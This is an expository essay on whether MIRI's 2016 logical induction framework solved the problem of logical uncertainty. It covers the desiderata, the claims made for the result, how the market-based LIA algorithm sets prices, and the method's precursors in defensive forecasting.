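# Whether logical induction solved the problem of logical uncertainty

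## The problem, the 2016 answer and what was claimed for it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to work out. The usual example is a far digit of π. The definition of π determines every digit, but before calculating this one, a sensible person treats the ten possible values as about equally likely. Standard probability theory does not allow this, and statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a way to allow it since at least 1950.

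In September 2016 five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the theory behind safe AI, proposed an answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) stated the logical induction criterion, a condition that a reasoner's probabilities ought to meet, and gave an algorithm that meets it. The criterion treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no quickly computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit from them at limited risk. It is less clear how much of the problem this settled, and the researchers described this differently at different times.

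### Two ways of not knowing

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the problem with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. You might know exactly which program it runs and still be unable to say what the output will be. If the input depends on a coin toss you did not see, your uncertainty is empirical, and you can remove it only by looking at how the coin landed. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and you have not done the calculation, your uncertainty is logical, and you can remove it by thinking alone.

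Most real cases mix the two. In the April 2016 MIRI post *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, describes a program that has to choose between two standard sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular set of data. Quicksort is usually faster. Running both would show whether it is faster on these data, but that would defeat the purpose. The program has plenty of relevant information, but probability theory has no rule for using it.

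Mathematicians are in this position all the time. The 2016 paper opens with the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Both had "quite a bit of evidence" behind them at the time but no proof. When Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gaps between primes in 2014, the authors felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, but they could not say by how much.

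### Logical omniscience

Bayes' theorem tells a reasoner how to revise beliefs about the coin. For the digit it is no help, and a short argument shows why. Write φ for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the rules of arithmetic by calculation alone, so it follows from any premise you like, "1 + 1 = 2" included. Now, the laws of probability contain the rule that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because a claim cannot be more probable than something it guarantees. Put "1 + 1 = 2" for A and φ for B, and the result is

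Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ).

Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of φ. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes them certain of that instead, and Pr(φ) is 0. Either way, standard probability theory rules out the sensible answer, about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this observation to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The problem arises because the theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, an assumption called logical omniscience.

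A formal theory has a precise language, a list of starting assumptions (axioms), and mechanical rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A computer can check each step, so a program can also search blindly for proofs and print theorems forever. Peano arithmetic is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms govern addition and multiplication and include the principle of mathematical induction, and its language can describe the run of any computer program. The theory can therefore prove every correct claim about a given digit of π, though the proof may be as long as the calculation.

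Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and equal 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the theory refutes. Coherence leaves room for some doubt because, as Kurt Gödel showed, Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes some sentences. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on a mathematicians' blog, explains this doubt as uncertainty about which of the many structures that satisfy the axioms is the true system of whole numbers. Oddly, then, a coherent reasoner can be unsure about questions that no proof from the axioms will ever settle, but not about a digit of π, which could be calculated given enough time.

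In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three MIRI papers. One reviewer objected to Soares's statement that the axioms of probability force every provable sentence to have probability 1 and every refutable sentence to have probability 0, since only coherent distributions have that feature. Soares (2016) conceded this in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. A distribution can have one variable called "φ" and an unrelated one called "not φ", but then the names are only labels, and the distribution is useless for reasoning about φ. Coherence therefore has to be weakened, and the difficulty is doing so while keeping probabilities that are useful for prediction.

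The classic defence of coherence has the same problem. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a digit is even, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is odd, has spent $1.20 to win back exactly $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this sort in the 1930s to defend the laws of probability as laws of rational belief. But a bookie who has calculated the 87,653rd digit can take a guaranteed profit from any customer who prices φ strictly between nothing and $1. The bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the customer does not, as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, so only a logically omniscient customer is safe.

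Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 suggested relaxing the rule Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) until somebody has proved that A implies B. That removes the absurdity but doesn't answer the original question of what to believe before the proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require a reasoner to be safe only from betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly.

### The seventeen desiderata

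Researchers have no agreed test for a solution. They have tended to list properties that a good reasoner under logical uncertainty should have, and then ask which of them are compatible. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 such desiderata, most of which had appeared in earlier work, and assessed their own algorithm against them. The desiderata below keep their original numbers but are grouped by subject.

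| Subject | Desideratum | What it asks for | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2. Coherence in the limit | Given unlimited time, the probabilities become coherent | Met |
| | 3. Approximate coherence | Related claims get probabilities that fit together before anyone has proved either claim | Met |
| | 16. Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would hold if something logically impossible were true | Unclear |
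| Learning from patterns | 4. Statistical patterns | With nothing better to go on, use the rate at which similar claims are true | Met |
| | 5. Calibration | Of the claims given 30%, about 30% turn out true | Met |
| | 8. Universal inductivity | Given enough time, predict at least as well as the best known ideal predictor of sequences | Met |
| | 13. Gaifman inductivity | Confidence in a universal generalisation approaches certainty as the cases seen approach all cases | Impossible together with 1 and 2 |
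| Open-mindedness | 6. Non-dogmatism | No probability stays stuck at 0 or 1 without a disproof or a proof | Met |
| | 7. Uniform non-dogmatism | Some positive probability for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Met |
| Revising beliefs | 9. Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Met |
| | 17. Use of old evidence | A new theory gains credit for explaining facts already known | Unclear |
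| Self-knowledge | 10. Introspection | A reasoner that knows something also knows that it knows it | Met |
| | 11. Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones | Met |
| Betting | 12. Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Met |
| Computation | 1. Computable approximability | A program can calculate the probabilities and keep refining them | Met |
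| | 14. Efficiency | The program runs fast enough to use | Not met |
| | 15. Decision rationality | The reasoner can direct its effort at the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |

Approximate coherence (desideratum 3) applies, for example, to the claims "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" about a slow program prg. Once a reasoner has noticed that a program cannot give two outputs at once, its probabilities for the two claims should add up to at most 1, whether or not it can run the program. Coherence in the limit alone would let the reasoner give both claims 100% until the day the program finishes, then correct itself.

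Several earlier proposals failed to satisfy uniform non-dogmatism. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because induction requires a separate axiom for each property of numbers. Soares explains that a method that treats those axioms as independent guesses gives probability zero to their all being true. Such a method cannot be used to reason from the assumption that arithmetic is correct.

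Mathematicians answer counterpossible questions with ease. In 1993, a year before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a number theorist would have said that if the theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves must exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, classical logic also allows the absurd answer that 1 = 2, because anything follows from a contradiction. The old-evidence problem comes from physics. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory does not predict, and when Einstein's theory yielded the right figure, physicists rightly took this as strong support for it. But if a fact e is already certain, then Pr(e) = 1, and by Bayes' theorem the probability of a theory T given e is the same as the probability T had before, so e adds no support.

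The algorithm meets twelve of the seventeen desiderata, but it was built to meet only 1 and 12. "Logical Induction" then proves that formal versions of 2 to 11 follow. This is the paper's main evidence that the criterion captures something real, and it is decent evidence, since most of the list predates the criterion by decades. The result is less impressive for two reasons. Desideratum 12 counts as met because the paper uses its own formal version of it, the logical induction criterion. And many of the other properties hold only in the long run, with errors that may shrink very slowly. The paper grants that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm does on such items, and says that introspection may not be desirable at all.

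### The state of play in April 2016

Five months before the paper, MIRI could achieve something like desideratum 3 or something like desideratum 4, but not both with one algorithm. It announced this in an April post presenting two technical papers that grew out of Scott Garrabrant's work.

*Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relations between claims. When its predictor receives a series of sentences that provably exclude one another, or a series in which each sentence provably implies the next, its probabilities start to fit the pattern "before too long", in a technical sense. This holds even when the individual proofs are enormous.

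*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* dealt with frequencies. In the setting, roughly as Soares describes it, someone lists all computer programs, starts running them, and reveals each result when that program halts, while a predictor forecasts the results still to come. The predictor may wait arbitrarily long for an answer, which breaks the standard technique of giving more weight to forecasters with better records. Suppose a single coin toss decides a long run of outcomes. If it comes up heads, a forecaster that always predicts 1 is right every time, and its record looks superb because of one lucky toss. The MIRI algorithm scores forecasters only on sparse, independent predictions. It converges on the best available forecasts for predictable sequences, but the paper gives only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

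Neither ability is enough alone. A predictor that respects logical relations will not give the ten possible values of a distant digit of π probabilities that add up to more than 1, but it could still put nearly all the probability on 9. A predictor that tracks frequencies settles on 10% for each value, but it is not guaranteed to detect that two claims about an unfamiliar program cannot both be true. The two methods, one from mathematical logic and the other from machine learning, did not combine, and neither helped with the other's task. Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was very compelling by itself, but MIRI was mainly interested in the clash between them.

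At a public question session on 12 October, a colleague said that Garrabrant had found the way to combine them while walking to work (MIRI, 2016).

### The record of claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) is the most cautious of these documents. It calls logical induction "a partial solution" and "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty", and says the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. On whether logical induction solves all the problems of reasoning with limited powers of deduction, it says "Far from it!" A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), claims only an approach in its title.

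MIRI made its boldest official claim in its announcement of 12 September, *New paper* (2016), which Soares wrote. He compared logical induction with the ideal method for predicting any sequence of observations that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. Solomonoff's method considers every hypothesis that a computer could simulate, favours the simpler ones, and updates by Bayes' theorem. No computer can carry it out in full, but it is the standard picture of ideal learning from experience. It does not help with mathematical sentences, however, and Soares wrote that "Logical induction closes this gap." The same paragraph calls the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical", so the gap he meant was the lack of an ideal, not of a tool. MIRI's newsletter of 9 October (MIRI, 2016) made a looser claim, that the algorithm "learns to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical, empirical, and self-referential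 claims".

Three days later, in the question session, Soares was both prouder and more modest. A year earlier Soares had named five big open problems and hoped for serious progress on any one of them within five years:

- asymptotically good reasoning under logical uncertainty
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a set of goals
- learning about an environment from inside it
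- working out what a system's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
- reasoning about reasoners smarter than oneself.

Soares, MIRI's director, now said that logical induction "represents serious progress on two (maybe three)" of these. He did not specify which, though the item on logical uncertainty must be among them. Elsewhere in the session he said that the result answers "a bunch of longstanding philosophical problems", but also that "it isn't that big a result", because it is one step on a path and does not give anyone a tool for making an actual AI system safe.

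Another answer in the session forecast how the paper would be received by machine-learning researchers who already saw AIXI, an idealised agent built on Solomonoff's theory, as useful. It gave a 70% chance that, of those who spent a couple of hours on the paper, at least 40% would find logical induction at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. Someone who expected the field to hail the problem as solved would have made a stronger forecast.

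Andrew Critch, one of the five authors, gave talks on the result. In a table in the slides for *Logical Induction*, Critch compares three theories. Rational choice theory and probability theory each have an ideal agent and axioms that define it. For logical uncertainty, Critch lists the "Garrabrant inductor" as the ideal agent but frankly puts three question marks in place of the axioms. At a University of Pennsylvania seminar that November, Critch (2016), in *Logic and Computation Seminar*, asked whether there is "some principled way" to assign probabilities to conjectures before anyone proves or disproves them, and presented the algorithm as one.

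Outsiders were interested and mostly careful. Peter (2016), an investor who blogs under that name, called it "a potentially important result" in *Logical Induction*, two days after the announcement. Yuan was excited by the ideas and hoped mathematicians would pay attention. According to MIRI, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought the paper important and theoretically interesting, whereas Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it.

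Later reference pages claimed slightly more than the paper did, though one was then toned down. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Induction* entry once credited Garrabrant and other researchers with "the first formal account" of how to reason under logical uncertainty. An editor changed this to "a formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty", which is also the wording in LessWrong's *Logical Induction*, last edited in August 2020. "First" would have been hard to defend, because the 2016 paper itself cites many earlier formal proposals. None of these sources claimed that logical induction had solved the problem outright.

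### What "solved" could mean

Whether logical induction solved the problem depends largely on what one wanted from a solution. One possible aim was a correct definition of good reasoning, which would do for logical uncertainty what the axioms of probability do for coins and dice. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, in 2015, Soares hoped for such a theory, one that would explain how to reason well about a world larger than oneself. "Closes this gap" is a claim of this type, and so is the paper's milder "a portion". Judging either claim means asking whether all reasonable reasoning, and only reasonable reasoning, meets the criterion. Running time is irrelevant to that question. When a reviewer complained that one of the April algorithms would take exponential time, Soares replied that earlier formal ideals could not be computed at all, so even "doubly exponential" counted as progress.

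A mathematician with a conjecture, or a programmer with a slow program, would want a usable method. Logical inductors don't provide one, and "Logical Induction" acknowledges that they "are not intended for practical use" and have "abysmal runtime". Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that practical methods would be derived from them. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to run in practice, but its basic approach of consulting many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues thought that a market of simple traders confined to a narrow subject might work in a similar way, and they left this as an open empirical question.

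MIRI cared most about a foundation for decision-making. Imagine two copies of one deterministic program playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Ideally, each copy would reason that if it cooperates, so will the other. But the program has only one possible output, so one of the two options it is weighing is logically impossible. Soares argues that the program needs probabilities for claims such as "the function I am computing outputs *cooperate*", at least one of which is logically false, and that only a theory of logical uncertainty could supply them. Desiderata 15 and 16 therefore matter more than their place near the bottom of the list suggests, and the paper does not claim to satisfy either.

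The philosopher David Corfield took up desideratum 15 in the discussion under Yuan's post. The algorithm cannot focus on a chosen conjecture and look for evidence about it. Corfield asked whether the source of a mathematician's reasoned belief in a conjecture wasn't one of the most interesting parts of the subject. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another co-author, answered that a logical inductor will eventually exploit any analogy between two families of statements that a fast program can spell out. Soares joined the thread a week later, after the mathematical physicist John Baez had brought up the resources that thinking requires. Soares wrote that logical induction "definitely gives us a start" on a theory of reasoners with limited resources, and listed unsolved questions, including how such a reasoner should choose which computations to run.

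## How logical induction assigns probabilities to sentences

Each day in logical induction, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence in the language, and betting strategies try to profit from the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm for setting the prices LIA.

### Proofs, worlds and prices

The theorem prover is a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never removes one. In the standard example, the set for day n, written Dₙ, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. If the shortest proof that the 87,653rd digit of π is even were a million characters long, this process would output that sentence on day one million. The reasoner is meant to assign it a sensible probability much sooner.

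The deductive process gives LIA theorems without explanations. Suppose somebody numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic in an arbitrary order. LIA then receives only messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false", and has to find patterns in them.

A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Propositional logic treats a basic sentence such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" as a single unit. It rules out any world that makes both this sentence and its negation true, but a world in which the digit is both a 7 and an 8 stays plausible until the deductive process releases something that excludes it. A program can apply this weak standard to any finite set of sentences by trying all the combinations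 of true and false, whereas no program can decide in general whether a sentence is consistent with Peano arithmetic. The weakness does not matter in the long run, because the process also releases the axioms that govern "for every" and "there exists", and so eventually eliminates every world that conflicts with the theory.

The reasoner's belief in a sentence φ on day n is a price, Pₙ(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each day, LIA lists prices for finitely many sentences and leaves the rest at zero. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for explicit lists to separate what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even.

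### Traders and their orders

A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner must buy and sell any number of shares, including fractions, at the posted price.

A trader is a strategy for betting against these prices. For each day n it supplies a formula that turns the price history, including day n's own prices, into an order for shares in finitely many sentences, with negative numbers for sales. Take an order for 3 shares of φ and −2 shares of ψ. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, the trader pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so the order costs 60 cents. In general, if the formula asks for s₁ shares of φ₁, s₂ shares of φ₂ and so on, the day's trade is

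Tₙ = s₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + s₂·(φ₂ − Pₙ(φ₂)) + …

Each bracket stands for one share and the cash that pays for it, so every trade is worth zero at that day's prices. In a plausible world, each share is worth either $1 or nothing. A trader gains only when the shares are worth more in the plausible worlds than their market price.

A trader's formula can use only past and present prices and fractions, combined by adding, multiplying or taking the larger of two quantities. It can also divide, but only in the form 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in the prices makes only a tiny change in the order. A rule such as "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, otherwise sell one" is not allowed, because the order jumps at 50 cents.

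In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader can still profit by comparing φ with its double negation, "not not φ". It buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, each in an amount equal to the price difference. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the extra cent. The trader doesn't need to estimate whether φ is true or interpret what it means.

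The last restriction is that a trader must be efficiently computable, which means it must write down its formula for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. The trader does not have to check the sentences it bets on within that limit. It can bet on what a very slow program will output for input n without running the program, because naming the program and the input is quick. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for mathematical convenience. Allowing only linear-time traders would give a market that misses more patterns but works in the same way.

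### What it means to exploit a market

After n days the trader has made the trades T₁ to Tₙ. Any world W gives the resulting portfolio a definite value, namely the trader's cash, which may be negative, plus $1 for each share in a sentence that is true in W (and minus $1 for each such share the trader has sold). Now collect these values for every day, using on each day only the worlds that are plausible then:

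{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

A trader exploits the market if the set of its plausible net worths is bounded below but not above. In other words, its plausible losses never exceed some fixed sum, but there is no limit to how much it might gain.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process.

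As the simplest case of exploitation, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose also that the deductive process first releases "1 + 1 = 2" on day 10, and that nothing released earlier determines whether the sentence is true.

| Day | Shares held | Cash spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
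| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

Through day 9, some plausible worlds make "1 + 1 = 2" false, and in those worlds the trader loses the money it spent. From day 10, no plausible world does, so the trader is certain to gain 50 cents on each new share. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and rises without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

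The market could have avoided exploitation by correcting its price. Suppose that from day 11 it closed half of the remaining gap to $1 every day, charging 75 cents, then 87.5 cents, and so on. The later shares would earn the trader 25 cents, then 12.5 cents, and so on, adding up to 50 cents, so the trader's total gain would never pass $5.50. A logical inductor can lose money in this way because the criterion forbids only losses that grow without limit.

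The other example involves sentences that Peano arithmetic never decides. Let φ and ψ be sentences such that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. One such pair is a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes, together with its negation. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Net of that $5, the portfolio is worth −$5 in a world where both sentences are false, +$5 where exactly one is true, and +$15 where both are true. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", no plausible world makes both false, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the trader can keep buying at those prices every day, it exploits the market.

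In an ordinary prediction market these bets would never pay, because nobody would ever settle either question. Garrabrant and colleagues first explain exploitation through a market maker who pays $1 when the deductive process releases a sentence, but they add that this picture is incomplete because it leaves out bets that never settle. With plausible worlds, traders get credit for arbitrage between sentences even if neither sentence is ever settled. This makes a market easier to exploit, so the criterion is harder to meet.

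### Why orders must be continuous

Traders' orders can depend on the day's prices, but to avoid losses the market has to take those orders into account when setting the prices. This circularity becomes an obstacle when a sentence is about the market itself, though it seems harmless for ordinary sentences.

Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". Arithmetic can express such a sentence for each day, using the technique Gödel used to build a sentence about its own provability. Consider a trader that buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. At a price of 49 cents, χ is true, so the share will pay $1 and the buyer gains 51 cents. At 50 cents, χ is false, so the share will pay nothing and the seller keeps 50 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every possible price, once the deductive process has determined what the price was, so no market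 could avoid being exploited by this kind of trader.

The continuity condition excludes this strategy. The nearest permitted strategy might order 100 × (0.50 − price) shares, up to a limit of one share either way. It buys a whole share at 49 cents, buys a tenth of a share at 49.9 cents, and sells a whole share at 51 cents. Because the order changes continuously from buying to selling, the trader must do neither at some price, in this case 50 cents. At that price χ is false, but the trader gains nothing because it doesn't bet.

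Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as meaning that a trader can see prices only to finite precision. They prove that a logical inductor's prices for sentences like χ approach the threshold, whether it is 50 cents or 80. Anyone who could read the price exactly, however, would know immediately whether χ was true, and would see that the market's price of about 50 cents was far off. The market is guaranteed to be inexploitable only by traders who see prices slightly imprecisely. The example of the discontinuous trader shows that some restriction of this kind is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself, though other restrictions might also work. In the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, for example, hiding the prices and letting each trader see only random samples of true and false, drawn with the market's probabilities.

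### How LIA finds the prices

LIA has to withstand infinitely many traders. It combines them into a single very large trader and sets prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. It does this using three subroutines called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

**Budgeter** caps a trader's losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number, and scales down any order that could push the trader's net worth below −b in some plausible world. If an order would lose L dollars in a world where the trader has V dollars from its earlier trades, Budgeter multiplies the order by

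1 / max(1, L/(b + V)),

using whichever plausible world gives the smallest result. A trader that can afford the loss trades as usual. If the original strategy would already have been down by b dollars or more in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter stops it for good.

Whether the buyer of "1 + 1 = 2" makes money depends on its budget. With $3, it runs out of money on day 6, four days before the proof arrives, and never trades again. With $4, it runs out on day 8. With $5 or more, it still has money on day 10 and makes money forever after. Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a good strategy will need, so LIA tries every budget.

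**TradingFirm** adds up the traders' orders. It lists every efficiently computable trader by going through all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order formula in that time, TradingFirm uses it; otherwise, that trader makes no trades that day. The trader at position k in the list starts trading on day k. TradingFirm makes one copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b = 1, 2, 3, … and weights that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b).

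The weights limit the firm's total losses to $2, because a copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars and the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. They also ensure that if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, TradingFirm does too. Such a trader's losses have a limit, so its copies with large enough budgets behave exactly like the original and exploit the market as well. TradingFirm receives a fixed fraction of one such copy's unlimited gain, which is still unlimited, and can lose at most $2 on all the other copies.

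A computer can carry out this infinite sum. Only the first n traders are active on day n, and the program can calculate from the formulas the largest amount any of them could have lost so far. Budgeter changes nothing for copies with budgets above that amount, so all those copies of a given trader place the same order, and their weights add up to a simple fraction.

MarketMaker sets the prices, which would be easy if only one sentence were for sale. If the trader would switch from buying to selling at some price, MarketMaker sets that price and the trader does nothing. If the trader would buy at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1, the most a share can be worth. If the trader would sell at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at zero. The trader cannot gain in any of these cases.

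With many sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so MarketMaker must find the right prices for all of them together. The proof uses a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would order at the current prices, then cuts the result back to the range from 0 to 1. This rule is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. On that list, any sentence the trader wants to buy must already cost $1, since otherwise the rule would raise its price, and any sentence the trader wants to sell must already cost nothing. The trader therefore gains nothing in any world.

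Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding that list, and the exact prices may not be fractions. MarketMaker therefore goes through all possible lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader gains no more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Such lists exist close to the exact solution because orders are continuous. Each check is finite, since an order mentions finitely many sentences and there are finitely many ways to make them true or false, so the search must end, though it may take an extremely long time.

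On each day LIA gives TradingFirm the prices of all earlier days and receives the combined order formula, with the day's own prices still blank. It then passes the formula to MarketMaker, which fills in the prices. The proof that LIA is a logical inductor takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices. Then TradingFirm exploits them as well.
2. MarketMaker limits TradingFirm's gain to 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3, and so on. Its total gain stays below $1 in every world.
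3. A gain below $1 is not unlimited, so TradingFirm does not exploit the prices. This contradicts step 1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

Every step is computable, so a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and therefore for every theory whose axioms a program can list. The traders have strict time limits, but LIA has none because the theorem only requires it to be computable.

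The argument also limits how much LIA can lose to each trader. TradingFirm gains less than $1 overall and loses at most $2 on its other holdings, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the buyer of "1 + 1 = 2" were 20th on the list, which is earlier than we could expect of any real program. Its copy with a $5 budget could then gain up to about $100 million. At 50 cents a day, that bound alone would let the market misprice "1 + 1 = 2" for about 200 million days.

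MarketMaker never uses the deductive process, because it limits the trader's gains in all worlds, plausible or not. Theorems affect prices only through Budgeter and any proof-checking the traders do themselves. When the deductive process outputs φ, worlds in which φ is false are no longer plausible. Traders who have bet on φ then no longer have to cover a possible loss on those bets, while traders who keep betting against φ use up their budgets. The remaining traders are mostly buyers, so MarketMaker has to raise the price of φ. This is a very indirect way of learning from a proof, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede in their 2017 version that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent". They leave open whether there is a more principled account of how a single proof should change a single probability.

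The construction needs only some basic claims that can be true or false, which don't have to be mathematical, and a process that reports on them over time. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that the claims could be about the pixels of a webcam image, or about both pixels and arithmetic, which would let one system learn from observation and proof at the same time.

### What was borrowed and what was new

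Most of the components were familiar in 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their method as a combination of Solomonoff's approach and the logician Haim Gaifman's. In 1964 Gaifman defined coherent probabilities for the sentences of a formal language, and LIA assigns its prices to such sentences too. Solomonoff contributed the idea of consulting a list of all programs of a certain kind and giving less weight to later ones.

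"Logical Induction" (2016) changes Solomonoff's scheme in one important way, replacing experts that each predict everything with traders that can each specialise in one small pattern. For example, if φ and "not φ" together cost 70 cents, a trader can buy both and make 30 cents without working out which is true. Traders can specialise because the market prices already combine the contributions of all the other traders, so each trader only has to find something wrong with those prices. Thousands of these narrow corrections can add up to a model that no single trader could have produced.

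Learning through a betting market also predates logical induction. In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used similar mechanisms to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. Garrabrant and colleagues say their results can be seen as an extension of this work to all the sentences of a formal language. The time limit on traders draws partly on Scott Aaronson's 2013 argument that any answer to logical uncertainty must account for how hard computations are.

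The closest relative of MarketMaker is missing from the paper's survey of related work. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has named it as a historical precursor: a technique called defensive forecasting. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, a paper from 2005, describe a game with three players. In every round, Skeptic announces a continuous betting rule S, which gives the size of the bet for each possible forecast. Forecaster then announces a probability p for some yes-or-no event, and Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Skeptic's capital changes by

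S(p) × (y − p).

The theorem is that Forecaster can always prevent this capital from growing, whatever Reality does. The proof uses MarketMaker's method for a single sentence. Forecaster chooses a forecast at which Skeptic bets nothing. If there is none, Forecaster chooses 1 if Skeptic always bets on the event and 0 if Skeptic always bets against it.

The statistician Philip Dawid constructed a sequence to show that no forecasting method can be well calibrated on every sequence. In his sequence, which is another form of χ, the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Vovk and colleagues found that defensive forecasts for it tend to 0.5, and that no observer who measures the forecasts with finite precision can detect the error. Garrabrant and colleagues reached essentially the same resolution eleven years later.

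A second version of defensive forecasting allows Skeptic's bets to be discontinuous if Forecaster may choose forecasts at random. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives it from the continuous version by smoothing Skeptic's bets. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves the theorem for forecasts with many components, which is closer to pricing many sentences together. In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk credits Akimichi Takemura with a version of the theorem from 2004 and connects it with a lemma of Leonid Levin's about tests of randomness. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, provide a tutorial survey of defensive forecasting algorithms.

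Forecasting one event at a time can be practical. In an experiment on simulated data, Vovk and colleagues found each forecast by halving an interval ten times. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a 1 from its frequency so far. When the bits changed to all zeros, the defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly. When the bits then changed to all ones, the forecasts started to rise but paused around 0.5. MarketMaker's blind search through lists of prices takes much more computation, because it has to handle many linked sentences and an unrestricted mixture of traders.

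So the central step, choosing a price at which a known continuous gambler cannot win, was at least a decade old. Defensive forecasting requires each bet to be settled before the next round, but a proof may arrive millions of days after the bet or never arrive at all. In the meantime, the sentence has logical connections to infinitely many others. Garrabrant and colleagues added a way to value unsettled bets using the worlds that are still plausible, and they used the same worlds to decide how much each trader can afford to lose. This allowed them to extend a method for forecasting one event after another to pricing all the sentences in a language.

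## What the theorems prove and whether they vindicate the criterion

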